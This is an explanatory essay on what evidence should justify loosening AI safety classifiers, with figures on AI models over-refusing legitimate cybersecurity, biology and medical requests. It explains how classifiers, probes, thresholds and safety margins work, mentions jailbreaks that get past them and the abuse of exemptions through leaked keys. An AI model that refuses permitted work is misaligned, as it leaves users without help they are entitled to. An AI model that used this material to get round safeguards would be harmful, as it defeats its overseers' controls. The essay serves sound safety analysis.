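# Relaxing AI Safeguards: What Evidence Should Justify It in Each Domain of Harm

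## What counts as relaxing a safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that stops or limits harmful use of an AI model, such as training that makes the model decline certain requests, software that screens conversations, or rules about who can have which kind of account. Most safeguards also affect people who mean no harm. A filter against cyberattacks can stop an engineer from repairing her own company's software, and a filter against biological weapons can stop a patient from getting help understanding a blood test. Refusing, blocking or diverting legitimate requests like these is usually called over-refusal. When it does too much harm, the company offering the model may loosen the safeguard.

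Relaxing a safeguard means making any change that lets through requests or users it used to stop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, relaxed its limits on cybersecurity or biology at least three times in the second half of 2026. The term covers quite different acts, however. A company may let more security questions through because its filter has become better at recognising attacks, or because it has decided that some of those questions were never worth blocking. A test showing that the filter has improved would support the first change but not the second.

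### The layers a request passes through

The innermost layer is the model's training, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 gives results for this layer without the screening that Anthropic adds in its products. On test prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, the model responded harmlessly to 96.34% of the harmful requests and refused 0.09% of the benign ones. Both rates were higher in the consumer app, where standing instructions accompany each conversation, at 98.54% and 0.47%. Part of the difference may come from the app's settings, under which the model always reasons before it answers.

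Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model, read requests or answers, and trigger a block when they detect restricted content. Some are language models that work on the text itself. Others, known as probes, work on the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Probes need very little extra computation because the main model has already done most of it. For Opus 5, Anthropic uses a probe to screen all traffic and pass whatever it flags to a language-model classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first stage can flag far too much without disrupting users, because it only escalates and never refuses. In one system the paper describes, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second check, which takes more computation.

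When a classifier flags a request, the system can fall back to another model instead of refusing. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with this kind of fallback. Flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user received its answer with a notice. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

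Other layers work over days. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes offline monitoring, in which classifiers review conversations afterwards. These classifiers can be more powerful because no user is waiting. If monitoring finds abuse, a company can warn, restrict or ban the account. Access rules determine in advance which safeguards apply to which users. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as of November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only organisations that pass a verification programme can use Mythos.

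OpenAI uses similar layered safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the level of cyber capability that *Safety overview* (2026) calls Critical. For that model, OpenAI described training to refuse harmful cyber requests, further protections against misuse, monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity, and narrower access to the most advanced security work.

### Scores, thresholds and the safety margin

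Most classifiers of this kind return a score, often between 0 and 1, and the company picks a threshold. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write the rule as an inequality. If the score exceeds the threshold τ, the system can run a mitigation instead of simply continuing the answer. A false positive occurs when the safeguard stops content outside its intended scope, and a false negative, or miss, occurs when it lets through content inside that scope. Unless the classifier itself changes, the company can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

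Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured that trade-off for a probe built at the company Reflection AI. They tested it on 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 benign security requests. At a high threshold, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the benign ones. At a lower threshold, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%. If a hypothetical service received a million security requests, 100 of them harmful, and the same rates held, raising the threshold would flag about 37,000 fewer legitimate requests and miss about 11 more harmful ones. Whether that change is worthwhile depends on what someone could do with the 11 answers, which can't be determined from the classifier's properties.

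False-positive rates also depend on the traffic, not only on the classifier and the threshold. At the same lower threshold, the probe flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 benign coding sessions. Comparing rates before and after a change therefore means little unless the traffic stays the same.

A company can also choose to err on one side. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a safety margin: content that the company judges very likely benign and blocks on purpose, so that fewer harmful requests slip past. The margin is easiest to see against the four tiers into which Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests:

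- Prohibited use, such as ransomware and other malware.
- High-risk dual use, where "dual-use" means useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Penetration testing belongs here, and so does writing exploits, the code that turns a software flaw into a break-in.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly reachable systems or finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- Benign use, such as debugging and installing patches.

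For Fable 5, Anthropic meant to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk tiers. Its classifiers also blocked a large fraction of the low-risk tier and some plainly benign work. This extra blocking was the margin, which Anthropic made much larger than for any earlier launch.

The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past safeguards. Many jailbreaks reach only a little beyond the boundary, so if the margin is wide, what they reach is still mostly harmless. Anthropic put a bypass that Amazon researchers had found in June 2026 in this category, because it led Fable 5 to identify software flaws that several weaker models could also identify. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but, by the company's own account, flags more routine coding and debugging. Narrowing a margin adds risk even when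 every newly admitted request is harmless, because the next minor jailbreak starts closer to dangerous material. A sample of harmless requests that the old setting blocked is therefore not enough to justify the change.

### Six changes under one name

The simplest way to relax a safeguard is to change only its threshold. A company would do this if it moved the Reflection AI probe from its lower setting to its higher one. It could easily gather evidence by replaying the same labelled traffic at both settings, counting the additional harmful requests that pass at the higher one, and assessing how harmful they are. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of two errors, missed harmful requests and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

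Retraining for precision is more ambitious. The company keeps the safeguard's scope but builds a classifier that better separates harmful from benign content, in the hope of reducing false positives without increasing misses. Cunningham and colleagues ran their new system in the background on live traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of it, compared with 0.38% reported for the earlier generation. That drop alone proves little, since a classifier that never flagged anything would lower the rate further. The company must also prove that misses did not rise. Cunningham and colleagues reported that in more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This is evidence about determined attackers, and a fuller case would include both systems' miss rates on harmful requests. The August 2026 update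 in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but Anthropic published no miss rate with that figure.

A company can relax a safeguard by changing its policy to allow requests it used to forbid. For example, Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, while its classifiers still block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship most commercial software. A miss rate cannot justify this kind of change, because the newly allowed requests no longer count as misses. The company has to show that the content itself is acceptable.

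Anthropic argues that finding bugs in source code is a normal part of writing secure software, whereas attackers who lack the source tend to work on binaries. This seems fair as a generalisation, but attackers can also read the source code of open-source projects. Anthropic's own tests also show that Opus 5 has considerable ability to find bugs. With safeguards off, it made some progress on 79.4% of targets in a bug-finding exercise, compared with 80% for Claude Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. It was worse at turning flaws into working attacks, producing 4 complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5's classifiers catch nearly the same share of harmful requests as Fable 5's. This is useful to know, but it concerns material that is still forbidden and doesn't affect the case for the newly allowed material.

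An exemption lifts a safeguard for chosen users and keeps it for everyone else. For example, security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, one of several trusted access programmes, to have some of the blocks on Opus 5 removed. The content is no safer than before, so the evidence has to show whether the vetting admits the right people and whether anyone else can use their access. In 2025 Anthropic listed the abuse of exemptions as a possible way around its defences, and it hired outside firms to watch for access keys leaked from exempted organisations.

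A company can also relax a safeguard by softening the response when a classifier triggers, for example by sending the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. The user now gets an answer, so the company must show how much harm the weaker model's answer could do. That potential harm can change even if the classifier stays the same. When Fable 5 launched, the fallback for biology was Opus 4.8. By August it was Opus 5, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated chemical and biological tests. Anthropic cites other evidence that Mythos 5 remains stronger in this field, and Opus 5 has its own weapons classifiers. Even so, users whose requests triggered the fallback were now getting answers from a much better model than before, and a count of fallbacks would not show this change.

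Switching a safeguard off removes that layer of protection entirely. The nearest case is Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched alongside Fable 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, with the cyber safeguards lifted. Although this is an exemption from the public's point of view, the group uses the model without that layer, so Anthropic needs evidence that vetting, monitoring and any other remaining safeguards can hold the risk down.

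Announcements often blend these changes. With Claude Fable 5.1, the next version of the model, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes the drop partly to more precise classifiers and partly to a decision to allow vulnerability finding, but it also presents the whole drop as a reduction in false positives. Some of the drop cannot be, because Fable 5's written policy was to block searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find, so those interventions were intended. Without a breakdown by cause, outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop needs proof about missed harmful requests and how much needs an argument that the newly allowed content is acceptable. The same problem applies to Opus 5, whose classifiers Anthropic expected to make roughly 85% fewer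 interventions than Fable 5's, according to SecurityWeek.

### Why the answer depends on the domain

Companies decide whether to relax safeguards separately for each harm domain, because the same number of extra harmful answers can matter more in one domain than in another. Eleven extra answers might mean eleven crude phishing tools or eleven steps towards a pathogen. A harm domain is a class of misuse with its own threat, severity and users. Any comparison across domains rests partly on judgement, most of all when it involves sexual content or self-harm.

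| Domain | Severity at worst | Reversibility | Legitimate users | How soon harm would be noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Mass death | None for the dead; an outbreak can spread past the point of release | Few for work close to weapons; very many for health and study questions | Late: preparation may take weeks or months and stay hidden until release |
| Cyberattack | From one stolen account to failures in power or banking | Partial: owners can patch and restore systems but cannot recall stolen data | Very many: programmers, administrators, security staff | At once for ransomware; months later for a quiet intrusion |
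| Sexual content | Low for fiction about consenting adults; grave where it involves children or real people | Little to reverse in private fiction; images of real people are very hard to withdraw | Many: adult readers and writers, educators, clinicians | Quickly if a victim or parent complains; otherwise perhaps never |
| Self-harm | Death or injury, one person at a time | None for a death; many crises pass | Very many: people in distress, relatives, clinicians, writers | Within hours for the family; often never for the company |

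The last column matters because a company that relaxes a safeguard and then watches for trouble is relying on harm to become visible in time. In biology, it may not. The weapons projects that worried Anthropic most in 2025 would take weeks to months and dozens of queries, and the company wrote that it could not quantify the risk from real-world statistics. A year without visible harm after a relaxation would therefore be weak evidence that the relaxation was safe. Some cyberattacks leave traces sooner, and attackers can no longer use a flaw once defenders find and patch it.

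In cybersecurity, Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful prompts look very much like common defensive requests and somewhat like everyday coding, so even a good classifier will interrupt a lot of legitimate work. In self-harm, a refusal can itself hurt someone who is asking for help, and failures are often a matter of degree. Opus 5's lapses on harmful prompts were concentrated in illegal drugs and disordered eating, where it sometimes gave more practical detail than harm reduction called for, such as numeric targets fitted to the user. Blocking the whole topic would be a poor way to fix that.

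Requests within a single domain also differ, so a company can relax a safeguard for some and keep it for others. A question about a lab result and a question about altering a virus both fall under biology, for example. Fable 5.1 will look for software vulnerabilities for any customer and answers many everyday medical questions that Fable 5 diverted at launch, but requests about life sciences research and development still go to an Opus model.

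## Measuring over-refusal

The usual argument for relaxing a safeguard is that it blocks too much legitimate work. A company making this argument has to measure how much legitimate work the safeguard blocks. It can send the model a fixed set of harmless requests and count the refusals, count blocks in live traffic, or collect complaints. Each method misses something, and the same model can look strict or lenient depending on which figure the company reports.

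### Test sets of harmless requests

The oldest test sets consist of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. Each is a short, simple, standalone question in English. According to the paper, a refusal on XSTest reveals a weakness, but a good score doesn't prove that a model will handle other requests well. Small changes in wording could also make a model answer a prompt it had refused.

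*OR-Bench* (2024) started from 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, rewrote each request into five new prompts, and kept the roughly 80,000 that passed a safety check. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused 73% of them. Newer models refused far fewer, so *OR-Bench* added a subset of about a thousand safe prompts that at least three leading models had rejected. This subset distinguishes well between models, but it can't be used to estimate how often real users are refused, because every prompt in it was chosen for having been refused.

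By 2026, the older test sets could no longer distinguish between leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six production models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets close to saturated, with little room left for the models to improve their scores. A company can therefore publish an excellent score on such a set while its model still refuses many harder or more specialised requests. Jordan also logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals. This helps a company that wants to reduce over-refusal, because retraining the model doesn't affect requests that a classifier blocks.

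Ordinary benchmarks are an even worse guide to over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) describes two jailbreak defences that kept refusals below 1% on standard science, mathematics and coding questions, but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points over the undefended model.

The tests also differ on which models refuse too much. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares how several tests rank the same models. OR-Bench's ranking broadly matched the one from SSP-Bench's own questions, with a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean an identical order. XSTest's ranking had a weak negative correlation with it, at −0.16. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more benign ones. This is one more reason to ask for a miss rate when a company announces fewer refusals.

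### Tests for biology and cybersecurity

General test sets contain little of the specialist work that safeguards in biology and cybersecurity interrupt. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a serious pathogen, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. The paper scores each model with Youden's J, the share of dual-use prompts the model refused minus the share of benign prompts it refused. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

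| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly all the prompts, both benign and dual-use, and Llama 3.3 refused almost none of either kind. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts more than doubled while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%, so the stricter safeguards brought no benefit on this test. That is good evidence for loosening them again, although the test used plain prompts and so didn't measure whether the stricter version resists jailbreaks better.

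The count also depends on what qualifies as a refusal. Across all 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested, 20.0% of responses to benign prompts were refusals. Adding partial and evasive answers raises the figure to 38.0%.

A harder problem is deciding which requests a model ought to refuse. In RefusalBench, a request to design a protein that binds a bacterial toxin belongs to the dual-use tier, so refusing it improves the score. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) classes a very similar request, for peptides that bind a cobra toxin, as routine because it resembles work on antivenoms. A company could therefore improve its result on one test by doing worse on the other. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark can prescribe a single correct pattern of refusals.

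The test combines 61 routine tasks from published research with 46 invented ones that hide a hazard in an attached file, such as a protein sequence. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the systems refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had examined the data, and the filters seem to have reacted to words like "pathogen". A system can only refuse a hazard that it finds, so a low refusal rate on the hazardous tasks may reflect a lack of skill as well as a lenient policy.

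In cybersecurity, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) avoided the labelling problem by using 2,390 real prompts from a student cyber defence competition, where everyone asking was a legitimate defender. Three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, and 43.8% of those about system hardening (configuring a system to make it harder to attack). They refused 21.8% of the prompts that stated the user's authorisation, against 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements, the refusal rate for the same prompts fell to 13.7%. However, the models date from 2024 and the researchers counted vague, generic answers as refusals, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current model turns defenders away.

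All these tests give each refusal the same weight. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging requests partly by their defensive benefit and by how often legitimate users would make them. A measure of over-refusal could weight refusals by these two properties, so that blocking a common, valuable task would count for more.

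### Live traffic and the base rate

Only live traffic has the right mix of requests, but harmful requests are so rare in it that most of the requests even a good classifier stops are harmless. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will catch 9 or 10 harmful requests and stop about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 530 will be correct. If 1,000 requests in the million were harmful, the same classifier would catch 950 and wrongly stop about 4,995, so roughly one flag in six would be correct.

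When harm is this rare, the share of live traffic that a classifier blocks is nearly the same as its false-positive rate. A company can therefore estimate, without labelling any conversations, how often a safeguard blocks harmless requests. But the block rate is almost useless for measuring misses. If the classifier in the first example got much worse and caught only half of the harmful requests, total blocks would fall from about 5,009 to about 5,005, a change too small to notice on a dashboard. To measure misses, the company has to test the classifier on requests it already knows to be harmful.

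The shortcut also assumes that the safeguard targets only harmful requests. When a company blocks a whole field on purpose, as Anthropic did with biology on Claude Fable 5, most blocks may be intended, yet most of the people blocked may be legitimate. Someone then has to read a sample of the blocked requests to judge how much useful work they contain. Even that sample leaves out the requests people never sent because they gave up after their first few refusals.

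### What the percentage is a percentage of

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its benchmark index. For people asking about biology, the rate was close to 100%. All three figures can be true because each has a different denominator.

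A made-up example shows how much such figures can differ. Suppose users hold 1,000 sessions of 20 requests each. Of these 20,000 requests, 50 concern biology, and the safeguard blocks 40 of those 50, each in a different session.

| Denominator | Calculation | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 40 of 20,000 | 0.2% |
| Sessions | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| Biology requests | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Sessions in a product for nurses, if it had 100 sessions and 30 of the blocks | 30 of 100 | 30% |

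A company that wants to relax its biology safeguard should report the 80% figure, since it shows how much the safeguard burdens the people it affects. The 0.2% figure mostly reflects how rarely anyone asks about biology.

The same flag can also be more disruptive in one product than in another. Through the API, which developers use to build on the model, a flagged request to Fable 5 was refused unless the developer had switched on the fallback. Refusals disrupt agents more because a single refusal can end a long task. If each step of a 100-step task had an independent 0.5% chance of being wrongly blocked, about 39% of such tasks would be wrongly blocked at least once.

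### Complaints from users

User reports can reveal this kind of damage when an average hides it. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that after Fable 5's launch, users described harmless requests triggering the safeguards and sessions stopping partway through a task. A pseudonymous user also ran 120 textbook-style questions through the model and published the results in *fable5 classifier fpr*. The blocked questions included which senses are chemical and how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. In the user's coding tool, a block appeared as an error that could halt a whole session of cooperating agents.

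Examples like these are strong evidence that a classifier is blocking things it shouldn't, and engineers can use them to fix it, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Some people complain when a safeguard stops them, but many give up quietly. An attacker who gets a harmful answer has no reason to report it, so a company that relied on complaints would hear almost entirely about refusals.

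### Retraining on a written constitution

A company can reduce over-refusal without relaxing its rules if it trains a classifier to apply them more accurately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic does this. Staff write a constitution, a set of plain-language rules about what to block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked list included purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list included explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translate and rephrase these examples, add known jailbreak techniques, and train the classifier on the results and a pool of harmless requests.

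The allowed list matters most for over-refusal, because it gives the classifier examples of harmless material that resembles harmful material. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. To bring that down, the team greatly expanded the allowed list, varied the training examples more widely, and changed the thresholds. They set the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping extra refusals under fixed limits, such as 5 percentage points on OR-Bench. A good OR-Bench score is weak evidence that this system rarely over-refuses, because the team tuned the system to achieve one.

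| System | Refusals in live traffic | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | No universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts |
| 2025 improved version | About 1.74% | Lower attack success than the prototype when researchers replayed old attacks |
| 2025 chemical-weapons version | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Refused 95% of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, against 14% without classifiers |
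| 2026 successor | 0.05% | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts |

The two best-known results from 2025, 3,000 hours of human attacks and a 0.38-point increase in refusals, come from different systems. Human attackers tested a prototype that refused 44% of traffic. Only automated tests covered the version that was practical enough to use, which produced the 0.38-point increase. That increase was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. It was more noticeable on chemistry questions.

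The almost eightfold drop in refusals, to 0.05% in 2026, compares systems with different rules on different traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the older design for their own study, where it refused 0.073%. On that fairer comparison, refusals fell by about a third. The gain in robustness looks larger. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts on the rebuilt older system, and one in 198,000 attempts on the new one. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in the new one, so the result is encouraging but could partly be luck.

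### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to reduce over-refusal by changing how it trains its models. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that training a model either to comply or to refuse makes its response depend too much on how a request is worded. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full details for igniting a firework compound when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same facts.

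Safe-completion training evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's request. One automated grader scores the answer's safety (s) and another scores its helpfulness (h), each from 0 to 1. The reward is their product, r = h × s. A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it doesn't help. The model gets the most reward by helping as much as the policy allows, for example by giving a general explanation without the operational details, or a safe alternative.

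Yuan and colleagues trained two models that were meant to differ only in this respect and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It scored more than one point higher for helpfulness, on a four-point scale, on malicious prompts, where a helpful answer often means a warning or an alternative. It scored only slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts, which matter for over-refusal. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

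The unsafe answers that remained also tended to be less severe. When GPT-5 Thinking, which had this training, gave an unsafe answer to a biology prompt, graders rated the harm moderate or high in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3. A miss rate alone wouldn't show this difference. But the two models also differ in size, data and general ability, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the training method.

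OpenAI also changed what it allowed. Its old policy on wrongdoing ruled out anything too close to advice or instructions, while the new test is whether an answer would meaningfully help someone cause harm. For example, a broad overview of how car thieves work is now acceptable. Some of the extra helpfulness in OpenAI's products may therefore come from allowing more kinds of answers, and OpenAI has to show separately that allowing them is safe. The human evaluation helps here because the reviewers never saw OpenAI's policy. On prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the matched model, and preferred the safe-completion answer for helpfulness 53% of the time, against 30% for the other.

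### The August 2026 biology update

Anthropic's update to Fable 5 is the clearest public case of a company relaxing a safeguard because it blocked too much. At launch, Anthropic deliberately sent almost all biology requests to the fallback model. With earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. It no longer thought this was enough, partly because it worried about well-resourced attackers and partly because its new models could do more laboratory science. In one test, they beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

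The company expected the broad block to frustrate legitimate users. It judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

Over the following weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests across its products. Fable 5 itself could now answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks.

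Virology, toxicology, molecular design and other dual-use research stayed blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and said it would serve professionals in those fields through trusted access. By September it had set up an access programme with the US government for the biology capabilities of Mythos 5.1.

The 85% is a share of earlier fallbacks, so we can't tell from it how many biology requests the classifier still blocks. If it used to block 950 out of every 1,000, it would now block about 140. Researchers could have made most of those 140 requests. Everyday health questions probably far outnumber virology questions, so the total could have fallen by 85% without a virologist noticing any change.

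Better recognition explains only part of the drop. Anthropic's diagram of the update also shows a narrower safety margin, which is reasonable for questions about blood tests but gives less protection against minor jailbreaks.

Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it did not report a miss rate. "Generally" could mean 99% or 90% of the time, and in biology that difference could matter more than all the fallbacks the new classifier avoided. Anthropic could have run the old and new classifiers on the same set of harmful and dual-use requests and published both catch rates without revealing the requests.

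## Unequal costs and the burden of proof

A company can learn how often its safeguard gets in the way by counting wrongly blocked requests. To decide whether to relax the safeguard, it also has to compare the harm of wrongly blocking a request with the harm of wrongly allowing one. A patient whose question about a lab result goes to a weaker model usually loses a little time or gets a somewhat worse answer. Someone who gets help with a pathogen could, in very rare cases, kill a great many people.

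### The rule for a single request

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Call the cost of wrongly allowing a harmful request H, and the cost of wrongly blocking a legitimate one B. If the company allows the request, its expected cost is pH. If it blocks the request, its expected cost is (1 − p)B, since a block does damage only when the request was legitimate. Blocking is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

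p > B / (B + H)

The general principle is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). The simple version used here also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing.

Only the ratio of H to B affects the threshold. The ratios and amounts in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates of real costs. If wrongly allowing a request costs 20 times as much as wrongly blocking one (H = 20B), the company should block when the probability of harm exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. If H = 10,000B, the threshold falls to 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, and the company should block even a request that is 99.9% likely to be legitimate.

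A flag from the same classifier can therefore justify blocking a request in one domain but not in another. In the earlier example with 10 harmful requests in a million, about one flagged request in 530 was harmful. The company should let a flagged request through if H is 20B and block it if H is 10,000B.

This calculation needs a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. A score of 0.05 doesn't mean that 5% of such requests are harmful, especially if harmful examples were much more common in the training data than they are in live traffic.

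A fallback lowers the threshold because it makes wrongful blocks less harmful. If a weaker model's answer preserves 90% of the value for a legitimate user, B falls to a tenth of its old level. With H unchanged at 20 times the old B, the threshold drops from 4.8% to about 0.5%. So a company that offers a good fallback has reason to block more, provided the weaker model's answer is of little use to an attacker.

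### From one request to a whole class

When a company relaxes a safeguard, it usually changes how it treats a whole class of requests, such as all questions about finding flaws in source code. Four more quantities extend the rule to a class:

- n, the number of requests
- s, the share of them that are harmful
- q, the chance that helping with a harmful request leads to harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened
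- L, the loss if that harm occurs

The expected loss from allowing the class is n × s × q × L, and the loss from blocking it is n × (1 − s) × B. The two are equal when s = B / (B + qL), which is the earlier threshold with qL in place of H.

The harmful share is hard to estimate, so a company needs to know what happens if its estimate is off by a factor of ten. The table compares harmful shares of 0.1% and 1% for three classes, using invented numbers.

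| Class of request (illustrative) | Requests a month | Chance that help leads to harm | Loss | Expected harm at 0.1% | Expected harm at 1% | Cost of blocking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of politicians | 1,000,000 | 1 in 50 | 1,000B | 20,000B | 200,000B | About 1,000,000B | Allow at both shares |
| Finding software flaws | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 20,000B | 200,000B | 2,000,000B | About 1,000,000B | Allow at 0.1%, block at 1% |
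| Altering pathogens | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000,000B | 100,000B | 1,000,000B | About 10,000B | Block at both shares |

The error changes the decision only for software flaws, where the break-even share is about 0.5%. The decisions for pictures and pathogens stay the same, because their break-even shares are about 4.8% and 0.01%. A company with numbers like these should therefore focus on measuring the harmful share in cybersecurity. It should also expect that share to change, because attackers who gave up on a model while it refused them may come back once it stops refusing.

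The pathogen decision is much more sensitive to q. If the chance that help leads to harm were 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the expected harm at a 0.1% share would fall to 1,000B and allowing would become the better choice. Attacks with biological weapons are so rare that no company can estimate q from past cases, which is why evidence about uplift matters so much in biology.

The number of requests doesn't affect the comparison because it multiplies both sides, but it matters to a company that wants to keep the chance of a catastrophe below some ceiling. In the pathogen example, with a 0.1% harmful share, that chance (n × s × q) is 1 in 10,000 a month, or about 1 in 830 a year. A company might reject that risk however much legitimate work the relaxation would allow.

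### The case for a higher bar on removal

If a company weighs only expected harms and benefits, whether it should have a safeguard doesn't depend on whether it is adding or removing one. The argument for requiring stronger evidence for removal is that estimates of these harms and benefits are often badly wrong, and that wrongly removing a safeguard does damage that wrongly adding one doesn't. It has three premises: some harms are irreversible, nobody can take back knowledge once a model has released it, and a company that waits can still relax the safeguard later.

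Some harms, such as deaths, are irreversible. Irreversibility was Anthropic's main reason for blocking almost all biology on Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic judged that misuse could be catastrophic and cited a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

The objection is that blocking work can also lead to deaths. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. If a safeguard delays a drug like that by a year, the harm to patients who die in the meantime is as irreversible as the harm from a deadly attack, though nobody will trace their deaths to a blocked request. In cybersecurity, a developer who can't get help with a flaw may leave it open to a thief, and patching it later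 won't recover stolen data.

Both removing a safeguard and delaying its removal can therefore cause irreversible harm, and the premise supports a higher bar for removal only where its worst outcome is much worse than that of delay. This condition seems to hold for work close to biological weapons. A researcher blocked from the best model can still use a weaker one or apply for trusted access, and most blocked requests would have sped up a project by only hours or days, whereas an engineered outbreak could kill people in many countries. In cybersecurity the two worst outcomes are closer in severity, so the premise gives less reason to keep the existing block.

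**Nobody can take back knowledge once it is released.** A company can restore a classifier within days and ban an account at once, but the user keeps the answer. People who call a relaxation easy to reverse are usually thinking of the setting and overlooking the answers users received while the safeguard was relaxed.

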